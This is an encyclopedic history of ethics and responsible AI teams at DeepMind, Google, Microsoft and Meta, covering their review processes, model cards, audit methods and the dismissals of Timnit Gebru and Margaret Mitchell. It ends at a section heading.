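# In-house ethics and responsible AI teams at major AI companies: a history

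## The first ethics research teams, at DeepMind and Google (2014 to 2018)

An in-house ethics team studies, advises on or reviews the ethical and social effects of its own company's technology. Large artificial intelligence (AI) companies began to set up such teams in the mid-2010s, often under the heading of "responsible AI", their usual name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, misuse and other harms. According to *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, an Associated Press report by O'Brien and Lerman, by April 2019 it was hard to find a well-known technology firm without some initiative of this kind. Suspicion of these initiatives grew too, and Ben Wagner, a researcher interviewed for the report, spoke of "ethics-washing", the charge that a company displays ethics work to look good or avoid regulation without changing what it does.

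### Ethicists inside development teams

The academic model for this work is embedded ethics, in which ethicists join a development team and work on ethical questions while the technology is still being built. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, developed the idea for medical AI, after a shorter proposal in 2020. Ideally, they argue, the ethicist belongs to the team and takes part from the planning stage onward. Jeantine Lunshof did this for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering centre, where she attended lab meetings, co-wrote papers and helped draft research protocols. If money is short, an outside ethicist can attend meetings regularly instead. McLennan and colleagues reject calling in an ethicist only after developers have spotted a harm or come under outside pressure. They also want the team to agree at the start who makes decisions and how to handle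 disagreements.

These projects are small. In *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024), Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues drew on seven such projects in health AI that their groups had run since 2019. In one, two software engineers, a doctor and an ethicist built an algorithm to help with moral dilemmas in hospitals.

A corporate ethics team has to cover hundreds or thousands of engineers, most of whom its members never meet, and several layers of management may separate it from the people who decide on a launch. It is also paid by the company whose products it examines. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Bleher and Braun, 2023) counts the hiring of ethicists into big technology companies' engineering teams as a kind of embedded ethics, though few people had called it that. It warns that profit-driven power structures can leave these ethicists without influence, and it points out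 that embedded ethics lacks criteria for a good ethical judgement. McLennan and colleagues deliberately keep their ethicist out of governing the technology, because they think open conversation depends on that separation. A company may instead want its ethics staff to approve some projects and refuse others.

The label "ethics team" covers four different kinds of group. A research unit publishes studies and builds tools. An advisory committee, such as Microsoft's Aether Committee, meets periodically and gives opinions. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* treats the design of such a body as a set of choices that affect how much it can reduce risk. A review office examines individual projects against the company's principles, as Google's product review later did. A product-facing team works beside the engineers of a particular product and comes closest to embedded ethics. A company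 can have several of these groups at once.

AI safety teams usually work on different problems from ethics teams, such as dangerous capabilities or loss of human control, and the two are often organized separately. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* lists "technical safety" and "Ethics & Society" under separate headings. The division lasted. Google DeepMind (2024) described its council on extreme risks from powerful future systems, led by co-founder Shane Legg, as separate from its general responsibility council.

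Most of what matters about any of these groups is its mandate, staffing and reporting line. The mandate is what the company formally asks the team to do, and what the team can decide rather than only advise on. Staffing is how many people work there, who they are and what they know. The reporting line is the chain of managers above the team, which determines who can overrule, fund, move or close it.

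### DeepMind's unseen ethics board

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about £400 million and agreed, as part of the sale, to create an ethics board. Within two weeks, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on the board.

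Years later, 9to5Google, citing a profile of Hassabis in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement" in the year before the acquisition. The agreement would give the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. This went well beyond an advisory role, but it applied only to a technology that did not exist. The account relies on an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

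The public learned only the professions of the board's members. Hassabis described them as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and expected to disclose their names "shortly", according to *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but DeepMind never published them. Sources disagree about when the board first met. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) put the board's start in early 2016, while Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* gives August 2015. The earlier date is probably the better one, since Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The board had little to do with daily work, and Hassabis said in 2016 that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice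 when they planned new experiments.

DeepMind's first public ethical controversy was over patient data, not AGI. The company was building Streams, a phone app that alerts hospital clinicians to patients at risk. For this work, the Royal Free, a London hospital in the National Health Service (NHS), gave it the personal data of about 1.6 million patients without their prior consent. *New Scientist* revealed the arrangement in 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the hospital had broken data protection law.

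Suleyman said the ethics board dealt with AGI, a problem he placed ten to thirty years away, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, which cited *Wired UK*. Patient records fell outside the board's remit. DeepMind had set up a separate panel of nine outside experts in 2016 to review its health work. This panel did at least look at a real product, and it published an annual report in 2017, but its existence depended on decisions made above it. Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over the Streams team, and by April 2019 it was disbanding the panel, as Engadget reported in *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

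### DeepMind Ethics & Society

On 3 October 2017, three months after the regulator's finding, DeepMind launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (AI Business, 2017) reported that the company had been preparing it for eighteen months, which puts its origin before most of the scandal, even though the timing of the launch made it look like a response. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) said the unit aimed to show the people who build AI how to act on ethical principles, and to prepare society to foresee and steer the technology's effects.

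Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit together. Harding had worked in public policy at Google and, before that, as an adviser to the British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg. Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy. They began with eight full-time staff and planned to reach about 25 within a year.

Five principles governed the research. It was to

- serve the global social and environmental good;
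- be rigorous and rest on evidence;
- be transparent and open, including about who paid for it, a point that TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* picked out;
- draw on many disciplines and a diversity of voices;
- be collaborative and inclusive, with room for public opinion.

Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* (2017) listed the unit's six research areas: how AI affects the economy; who governs it and answers for it; how to manage its risks; which morals and values it should follow; how to keep it fair, transparent and respectful of privacy; and how it could help with the world's large problems. The unit planned to study topics including algorithmic bias, the future of work and lethal autonomous weapons.

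Six outside fellows advised the unit. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the former UN climate negotiator Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute. DeepMind did not pay them, and they signed no non-disclosure agreements, so they were free to criticise the company in public. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, quoted DeepMind as wanting "oversight" from them. That word overstates their role. Legassick and Harding's announcement described "advice and guidance" on the unit's research, and it did not give the fellows the right to inspect or stop DeepMind projects. Without a right to see internal work, they could object mainly to what was already public.

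Reporters disagreed about whether the staff would have more influence over DeepMind's own work. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for the company. Quartz saw no indication that it would examine DeepMind. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, as summarised by Silicon Republic, asked how a company could fund impartial research into a technology it hoped to profit from, and why DeepMind still would not name the members of its ethics board.

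The unit's later work partly bore out both expectations. SiliconANGLE had expected the first papers in 2018, but the best-known research came later. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, published in December 2021, sorted 21 risks from text-generating systems into six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Legassick co-wrote it, as did William Isaac, whom the Social Science Research Council lists as a member of DeepMind's Ethics and Society team. Google DeepMind still cited the paper in 2024 as an example of its responsible research. Anyone can use the paper's classification of harms, and it adequately serves the aim of helping society to anticipate AI.

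There is less evidence of help for DeepMind's own technologists. An undated DeepMind job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes a bioethicist who would identify risks in life-sciences research, carry out mitigations and make recommendations, mainly to guide the company's own teams during research and development. This role is much closer to embedded ethics than Quartz had expected. However, the bioethicist would influence projects through "recommendations", and the advertisement mentions no power to delay a project.

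The unit's reporting line is the least documented part of its history. Legassick and Harding named no manager above themselves in their announcement. Suleyman spoke for the unit in the press, which suggests that it answered to him or at least had his protection. If so, that ended in December 2019, when he left DeepMind for a policy role at Google (SiliconANGLE, *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team*, 2019).

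None of these documents gives a date for the unit's end. By May 2022, DeepMind (2022) was describing a leadership group from several disciplines as a place where it discussed responsibility. That September, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) used the company's operating principles to explain the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Most likely, DeepMind gradually absorbed the unit into company-wide processes that Google DeepMind's responsibility team later inherited.

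### Google's Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had come from Microsoft's research arm, founded a separate group at Google, the Ethical AI team, in 2017. Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead in 2018. She had just published *Gender Shades* with Joy Buolamwini, which tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

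The team belonged to Google's research division, under the company's head of AI, Jeff Dean. It reported through research managers and had no authority over product divisions. It could publish, build tools and offer advice, but engineers elsewhere in Google didn't have to follow that advice. Before the departures of Gebru and Mitchell made the team famous, it was known for methods that other people could use.

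The most widely used is the model card. Mitchell, Gebru and seven co-authors proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted in October 2018. A model card is a short document that comes with a trained AI model, like the leaflet that comes with a medicine. It has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

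Most of the work happens under the quantitative results, where developers report performance group by group. An average hides a lot. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time overall may be right for 99 per cent of nine-tenths of its users and for only 59 per cent of the rest. The card therefore gives results for single attributes, such as age or gender, and then for their combinations. In one worked example Mitchell and colleagues tested a smile detector on photographs of celebrities. They looked at the false discovery rate, which is the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong:

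false discovery rate = false positives / (false positives + true positives)

The rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, a fault that would have been less clear from separate figures for men and for older people. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the method is limited by the honesty of whoever fills in the card.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Mitchell, Gebru and other Google staff set out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where companies examine a product before it can hurt anyone. Internal auditors can have access to the training data, design documents and staff, while outside auditors usually see only the finished system.

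Their audit has five stages. In scoping, the auditors compare the proposed use with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could harm. In mapping, they work out who built each part, interview those people and begin a list of ways the system might fail. They then collect the documents that should exist, including model cards and the equivalent "datasheets" for training data, and treat any missing ones as a finding. During testing, they try to make the system fail and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, auditors and engineers compare the results with the principles and draw up a plan to fix the problems or, if they can't be fixed, to drop the product.

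Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an employer, and so some interests, with the people they audit. They demonstrated the procedure on an imaginary company whose client, a photo-booth firm, wanted cameras that take a picture when people smile. The exercise could not show what a real product manager would do when auditors advised against a launch.

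## How Google, Microsoft and Meta reviewed products for ethical risk (2018 to 2022)

By 2020, when Raji and colleagues published their audit procedure, ethics staff at Google, Microsoft and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) were already reviewing products. The three companies differed in who submitted a case, who examined it, who made the decision, and who could overrule it.

### Google's three levels of review

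In 2018 Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that applied the company's AI to military drones. That June Google published its AI Principles, which committed the company to fairness, privacy, safety, social benefit and accountability, and ruled out four kinds of work. Data Driven Daily lists these as technologies that cause harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and systems that breach international law or human rights.

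Jen Gennai co-wrote the principles with colleagues from several disciplines in 2017, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The protest therefore can't be the whole reason for the policy, though Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* described the policy as a response to it. The protest more likely explains why Google published the principles when it did.

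The principles were too general to settle individual cases, and in December 2018 Google announced a three-level review structure. Gennai's Responsible Innovation team ran the daily work and made the first assessments. It included user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed technical knowledge. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases, including any that affected several products. 9to5Google noted at the time that Google did not name the groups' leaders or members.

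*The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated Google summary, describes the steps. Any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also looked through new research papers and product ideas. They identified the principles that applied, estimated the scale of the possible benefits and harms, and looked for precedents in earlier cases. Specialists in privacy, security or fairness helped when needed. The reviewers then decided whether Google should pursue the application. If several products might be affected, the executive council decided instead. Decisions by the reviewers or the council could become precedents. The reviewers also recommended tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and ways to reduce the harms they had found.

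On paper, then, the reviewers could refuse a project, but the process for bringing projects to them looks weaker. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says a team "can request" a review before launch, which makes the review sound optional. Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* describes a central team dedicated to reviewing new AI before launch and does not mention that teams had a choice. The two descriptions leave it unclear whether a team could launch a product without a review if the reviewers had not spotted the product themselves.

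Gennai's team belonged to Global Affairs, as her title in Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai* indicates. Kent Walker ran that department, and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations lists responsible innovation among his duties, along with public policy, legal affairs and compliance. The team was therefore separate from the research division's Ethical AI team, and it was also independent of the product managers whose work it examined. However, a department responsible for legal and regulatory matters may care most about harms that could embarrass the company or get it sued.

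In the first six months, the reviewers completed more than 100 reviews and found that most projects fitted the principles. They changed research on lip-reading software to explain the benefits for disabled users and the limits of the model. They also held back a general-purpose face recognition service.

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other businesses, had two committees of its own, called Iced Tea and Lemonaid. Iced Tea examined building blocks that many customers could use, and Lemonaid examined systems that a single customer wanted Google to build (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*). Google was wary of developing one proposed building block, software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment, because managers could also use it to obstruct a union and a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents.

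The best-documented refusal is Lemonaid's rejection of a lending project, described in a Reuters report that Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). In September 2020 Google Cloud considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, and it expected this kind of credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October Lemonaid, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the project. Its members concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending and so might repeat past discrimination. They also told the sales team to skip every deal involving creditworthiness until researchers had found better ways to deal with bias.

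Google gave up business it wanted, which is good evidence that the vote had an effect. But the account comes from Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee. The refusal was also a postponement, as the committee told sales staff that the unit still hoped to build credit applications someday.

The second case began with the Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen executives and engineers, which appears to be the executive council that Google had announced in 2018. In 2020 it held back new services that read emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The next year Iced Tea began reviewing an existing service that sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The council's ruling served as a precedent, but it had covered new services, and Google had offered this one since 2015.

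In 2019 Google also recruited eight outside experts, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, to an advisory council that was to meet four times that year, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. Employees protested, and Google dissolved the council ten days after forming it, according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*.

### Microsoft's committee, office and Champs

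In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within days, users had it repeating hateful messages. According to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, Microsoft had few internal processes for governing such technology at the time.

Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research arm, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether Committee that year. The name stands for AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research. Eric Horvitz's website's *Aether Committee* gives 2016 as the founding date, while Microsoft has elsewhere dated the launch to 2017. The committee brought together experts in research, engineering, ethics, law and policy and commissioned working groups on particular subjects. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, from 2020, lists six:

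- sensitive uses of AI;
- bias and fairness;
- intelligibility and explanation;
- reliability and safety;
- interaction between humans and AI;
- engineering practices.

In an article on a case study by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, VentureBeat counted seven groups and said the committee had helped write the company's policy on defence contracts.

The sensitive uses group had the most influence on later procedure. In 2017 it proposed a test for deciding which projects need special review. A project qualifies if its use or misuse has a significant probability of

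1. causing an individual serious physical or psychological injury;
2. harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work or health care;
3. restricting human rights.

Microsoft has kept this definition almost unchanged.

Aether could advise but had no power to make or enforce policy. ITPro reported that this limit led Microsoft to create the Office of Responsible AI. ITPro dates the office to 2018, but Horvitz's website gives 2019. The later date fits better with Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, starting as the office's head in July 2019. The office writes the company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to apply them, works on public policy and reviews sensitive uses through a programme it took over from Aether. Microsoft also had a separate Ethics & Society team, which worked with product designers.

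The office's reporting line in these years is hard to establish. Microsoft's descriptions from 2020 and 2021 name no executive directly above Crampton. According to AI Council Toolkit's *Enterprise Patterns*, a guide to corporate AI governance, the office reports to the board of directors, but the guide describes a later structure, with a Responsible AI Council under Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) also mentions this structure. Microsoft calls its senior leadership team the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters.

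Microsoft calls the arrangement hub and spoke. The hub consists of Aether, the office, and an engineering group that builds tools. The spokes include the Responsible AI Champs, employees in engineering and sales whose managers nominate them. Microsoft describes their task as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". Champs explain the rules to colleagues, help them follow those rules, and pass difficult cases upward, all in addition to their full-time jobs.

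The Champs are the part of the system closest to embedded ethics, since they work inside the teams they advise. But unlike the ethicist McLennan and colleagues had in mind, a Champ may have little training in ethics and depends on the same managers as the rest of the team.

These review systems rely on ordinary staff to recognise cases that need review. In 2020, more than 145,000 Microsoft employees took a mandatory course that covered the sensitive-use process, according to Microsoft (2021). Just over 100 people had taken Google's comparable course when the company announced its review structure. Microsoft processed more than 200 sensitive-use reviews between July 2019 and January 2021.

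### The Responsible AI Standard

Sensitive-use review covers only some projects, so Microsoft also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for every team that builds an AI system. Microsoft issued the first version internally in late 2019, and ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tried it out. Some found it too open-ended and asked for concrete criteria. In June 2022, Microsoft publicly released a second version that is much more specific (Microsoft, 2022).

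Microsoft's review starts with an impact assessment, in which the product team describes the system's purpose, the people it affects and the harm it could do. The team completes the assessment early, usually while still defining the product, and reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever someone adds a new intended use, and before each new stage of release. If the answers match the definition of a sensitive use, the team must report the system to the Office of Responsible AI.

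Under the Standard, teams also set release criteria. For fairness, a team documents any minimum level of performance, such as accuracy, that the system should reach for every demographic group, and the largest difference between groups that it will accept. Microsoft had already had problems with such differences in speech recognition. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech recognition systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones, and Microsoft (2022) admitted that its pre-release testing had not covered the diversity of speech well enough.

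The Standard sets stricter requirements for procedure than for results. Each team proposes its own numerical targets. A team that misses its targets for human oversight does not automatically have to cancel the release, but it consults its reviewers, and in sensitive cases the Office of Responsible AI, and writes a plan for managing the shortfall until it can be fixed. For fairness, the team tries to improve the design, records any factors that justify the remaining differences and tells customers about them.

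Even so, while bringing its Azure Face service into line with the Standard, Microsoft decided to retire features that inferred emotional states, gender and age from photographs. Experts had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and that inferences from faces may not hold across populations.

### A face recognition request at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes one sensitive-use review from start to finish. A law enforcement agency wanted a face recognition system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

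1. *Intake.* A Microsoft employee submitted the three uses through a central reporting tool, which sends each case to the local Responsible AI Champ.
2. *Assessment.* The Champ gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer. At this stage staff also look for past cases that might settle the matter. They decided to send all three uses to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group.
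3. *Decision.* The working group took each use separately. It refused to support the traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the damage when the system made a mistake. A wrong match on the roadside could lead to a wrongful arrest, and studies had found more errors for women and minorities. For the two prison uses, the group allowed a proof of concept, meaning a limited trial.
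4. *Conditions.* Humans had to keep appropriate control of the system, and the customer had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft and come back before using the system for anything else.

If the working group had been unable to settle the case, the case could have gone to the full Aether Committee and then to the senior leadership team. When Aether ran the programme, leaders often received several options with the trade-offs of each, according to Horvitz's website.

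Microsoft doesn't name the agency or date the request. The traffic-stop decision resembles one Smith has described publicly, in which Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. In the published case, Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer chose to drop the traffic-stop use, so the refusal was never tested by an angry customer or an appeal from the sales department.

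Custom Neural Voice was a harder case because Microsoft itself wanted to sell it. The software imitates a person's voice from a short sample, so it can restore speech to people who have lost it but also produce convincing fakes. Crampton told Reuters that the sensitive uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith. Microsoft released it fully in February 2021 with restrictions. The company verifies that the speaker has consented, and a team that includes trained Champs approves each purchase.

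### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Facebook involved its ethics staff much earlier in a product's life. Margaret Stewart, a vice president of product design, established the central Responsible Innovation team in 2018, according to Facebook's *Margaret Stewart*. Zvika Krieger came from the World Economic Forum in 2020 to lead it. The team grew to about two dozen people, including engineers and ethicists, with backgrounds ranging from anthropology and neuroscience to civil rights law.

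Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, compared the team to a family doctor who catches problems early and refers patients to specialists. A product team would come to office hours or book a "Foresight Workshop", where the two teams worked out which of ten "dimensions" the product touched, including autonomy, economic security, fairness, privacy, safety and well-being. They tried to imagine the product's long-term effects, how people might misuse it, and who might have an unintended bad experience. A workshop might include a philosopher, a filmmaker and members of a community the product could affect. Employees could also comment from their own experience through an Inclusive Product Council. During the pandemic, the team advised designers of Covid-19 features to ask whether profiteers could exploit the features.

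Krieger wanted to be involved early enough to ask whether Facebook should build a product at all. An ethics check a week before launch was "not a real engagement", he said on a panel, according to Axios' *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud* (2021). He was also trying to persuade colleagues that his team was not a roadblock. This mattered because, in Stewart's account, the process began when a product team asked for support, so a team that expected unwelcome advice could choose not to ask. Other teams, such as those for privacy and safety, conducted the formal reviews before launch.

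PC Gamer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the team recommended against letting Facebook Dating users filter potential partners by race. This was the team's best-known advice, and Facebook left the filter out. Neowin's *Facebook dismantles its 'Responsible Innovation' team, but will remain 'safe and ethical'* described the team only as "involved" in that decision, so it is hard to tell how much its advice mattered.

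In a peer-reviewed paper discussed by Voices of VR, the outside researchers Applin and Flick examined Project Aria, a Facebook augmented reality project, against the company's own responsible innovation principles and found problems. Flick had earlier wondered whether Krieger's job was "just lip service".

In September 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. Krieger had left earlier that year, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. A spokesman, Eric Porterfield, told the *Journal* that Meta preferred to spend its resources on "more issue-specific teams", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*. He said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though Meta did not guarantee them new jobs.

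Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value that year (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Krieger said that when budgets tighten, "there's a higher bar in terms of how much impact" such teams have (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022, *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies*). He added that Meta still employed thousands of people to work on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because nobody wants to use a platform full of toxic speech.

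His explanation is plausible. Any preventive team will find it hard to prove its value to a manager looking for savings, because when its early advice succeeds, the result is often a feature that no one builds, whereas moderators can count the posts they remove.

### Could the ethics staff stop a launch?

At Meta, Krieger's team could question a plan and suggest changes, but the product team decided what to do with the advice.

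Microsoft's staff had more power. The working group refused one use of face recognition, the sensitive uses panel delayed a product for two years, and under the Standard a team needs its reviewers' approval before starting development. In the most important cases, however, senior leadership made the decision after the ethics staff had prepared it.

Google's reviewers had the clearest right to reject an application themselves, and Lemonaid voted to reject a deal that the business wanted. Executives took over when a case affected several products, so the reviewers had the least authority over cases where a refusal would have cost the company the most.

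Nearly all the refusals that Google and Microsoft have made public concern cloud services and custom work for business customers. For Microsoft's best-known AI products, Aether experts gave the product teams guidance instead. They studied early versions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 months before their general release.

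## Dismissals at Google, a closure at Microsoft and studies of the teams' power (2020 to 2024)

Language models were also at the centre of the best-known clash between a technology company and its own ethics researchers. These systems learn to interpret and produce language from huge collections of text, most of it from the web. By 2020 Google was using its BERT model in its search engine, and OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent sonnets, jokes and computer code. In September that year about 40 Google employees met to discuss the technology's future. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that two of the company's responsible AI teams attended, but that nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, which Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led.

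### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

That same month Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two decided to write a paper on the risks of these models. Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students joined them. They called the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* because, in their view, a language model puts words together from statistical patterns and, like a parrot, does not know what it is repeating. They relied on existing research and ran no experiments.

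MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft that covered four risks:

- Training uses a lot of energy. An earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one model, trained with a method that automatically searches for the best design, would produce 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. BERT's training produced about as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hurts marginalised communities most.
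- Web text contains racist and sexist language and under-represents people with little internet access. The collections are also too large for anyone to document or check properly.
- Companies can make money from models that manipulate language well, so research on smaller, carefully chosen datasets, or on real understanding, gets less attention.
- People easily mistake fluent text for meaningful text, which makes the models useful for misinformation. Errors can do harm too. In 2017 Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him.

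An academic who saw the submitted paper told Simonite that it was "middle of the road". Its subject was still awkward for Google because the company was building more powerful models of this kind.

### Gebru's departure

Gebru did not hide the paper. In October Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, encouraged her in a glowing annual review to help make language software consistent with the AI Principles. She told him about the draft, and he answered that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department. The paper passed an internal review, and the group submitted it to an academic conference on fairness. The dispute then took about two weeks:

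1. *The week before Thanksgiving.* Megan Kacholia, the executive above Gebru's manager, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google staff. The deadline was 27 November.
2. *26 November.* Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document listing the paper's faults. Kacholia had told him not to send it to her. By Gebru's account, it proposed no specific edits, complained that the paper was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.
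3. *27 November.* Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper.
4. *30 November.* Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw it or remove Google's name.
5. *1 December.* Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. In a separate email to a list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, she accused Google of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents.
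6. *2 December.* Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately. She said that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Dean gave Google's account the next day in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper but had received this one a day before the conference deadline, and that the group had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers from several departments then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

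Kacholia had already told Gebru's team on 2 December that she accepted Gebru's resignation. ACS reported that Gebru answered on Twitter that evening that she had not resigned. She had asked for conditions and expected to discuss them after her holiday. Her email to the list also disputed that the paper had surprised anyone. She had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment, and the public relations and policy staff had known about it for two months.

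The two accounts agree on most of the events. Gebru said that she would leave if Google refused, but she proposed to go later and in an orderly way. Google decided to end her employment that day instead, and Kacholia wrote that the end "should happen faster than your email reflects".

Dean's objection to the missing references may have been fair, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. The draft had 128 references, and Bender told MIT Technology Review she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

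Simonite could not establish who first wanted to stop it, or why. Some employees blamed the commercial importance of language models. Others suspected that responsible AI teams with closer ties to products thought Gebru was intruding on their work. Google said managers had been reluctant to share their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the new organisation

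More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest by 4 December. Two weeks after Gebru left, her team asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she was worried about retaliation against her supporters.

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021, saying she had triggered a security system, and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had moved confidential business documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.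 These explanations can both be true, since copying the notes could break the security rules even if she did it to document discrimination.

The Ethical AI team had now lost both its leaders. Bengio, who had supported them, left for Apple. Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive on its Advanced Technology Review Council, in charge of bringing together its responsible AI teams, including Ethical AI. She had shown interest in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper when Gebru mentioned it to her in the autumn. Dean said he was sorry that Google had not handled Gebru's departure more sensitively. The company also began to consider progress on diversity in top executives' performance reviews.

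Google also said that hundreds of its employees, a figure too vague to measure later growth against, worked on responsible AI and that it would expand their teams. More staff would not have restored the team's lost independence. Before the dispute, it had chosen its subjects more freely than the other responsible AI groups, which followed the company's business priorities more closely. Under the new rules, research on sensitive or commercial topics needed more input from lawyers and product teams.

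### Research that the employer must approve

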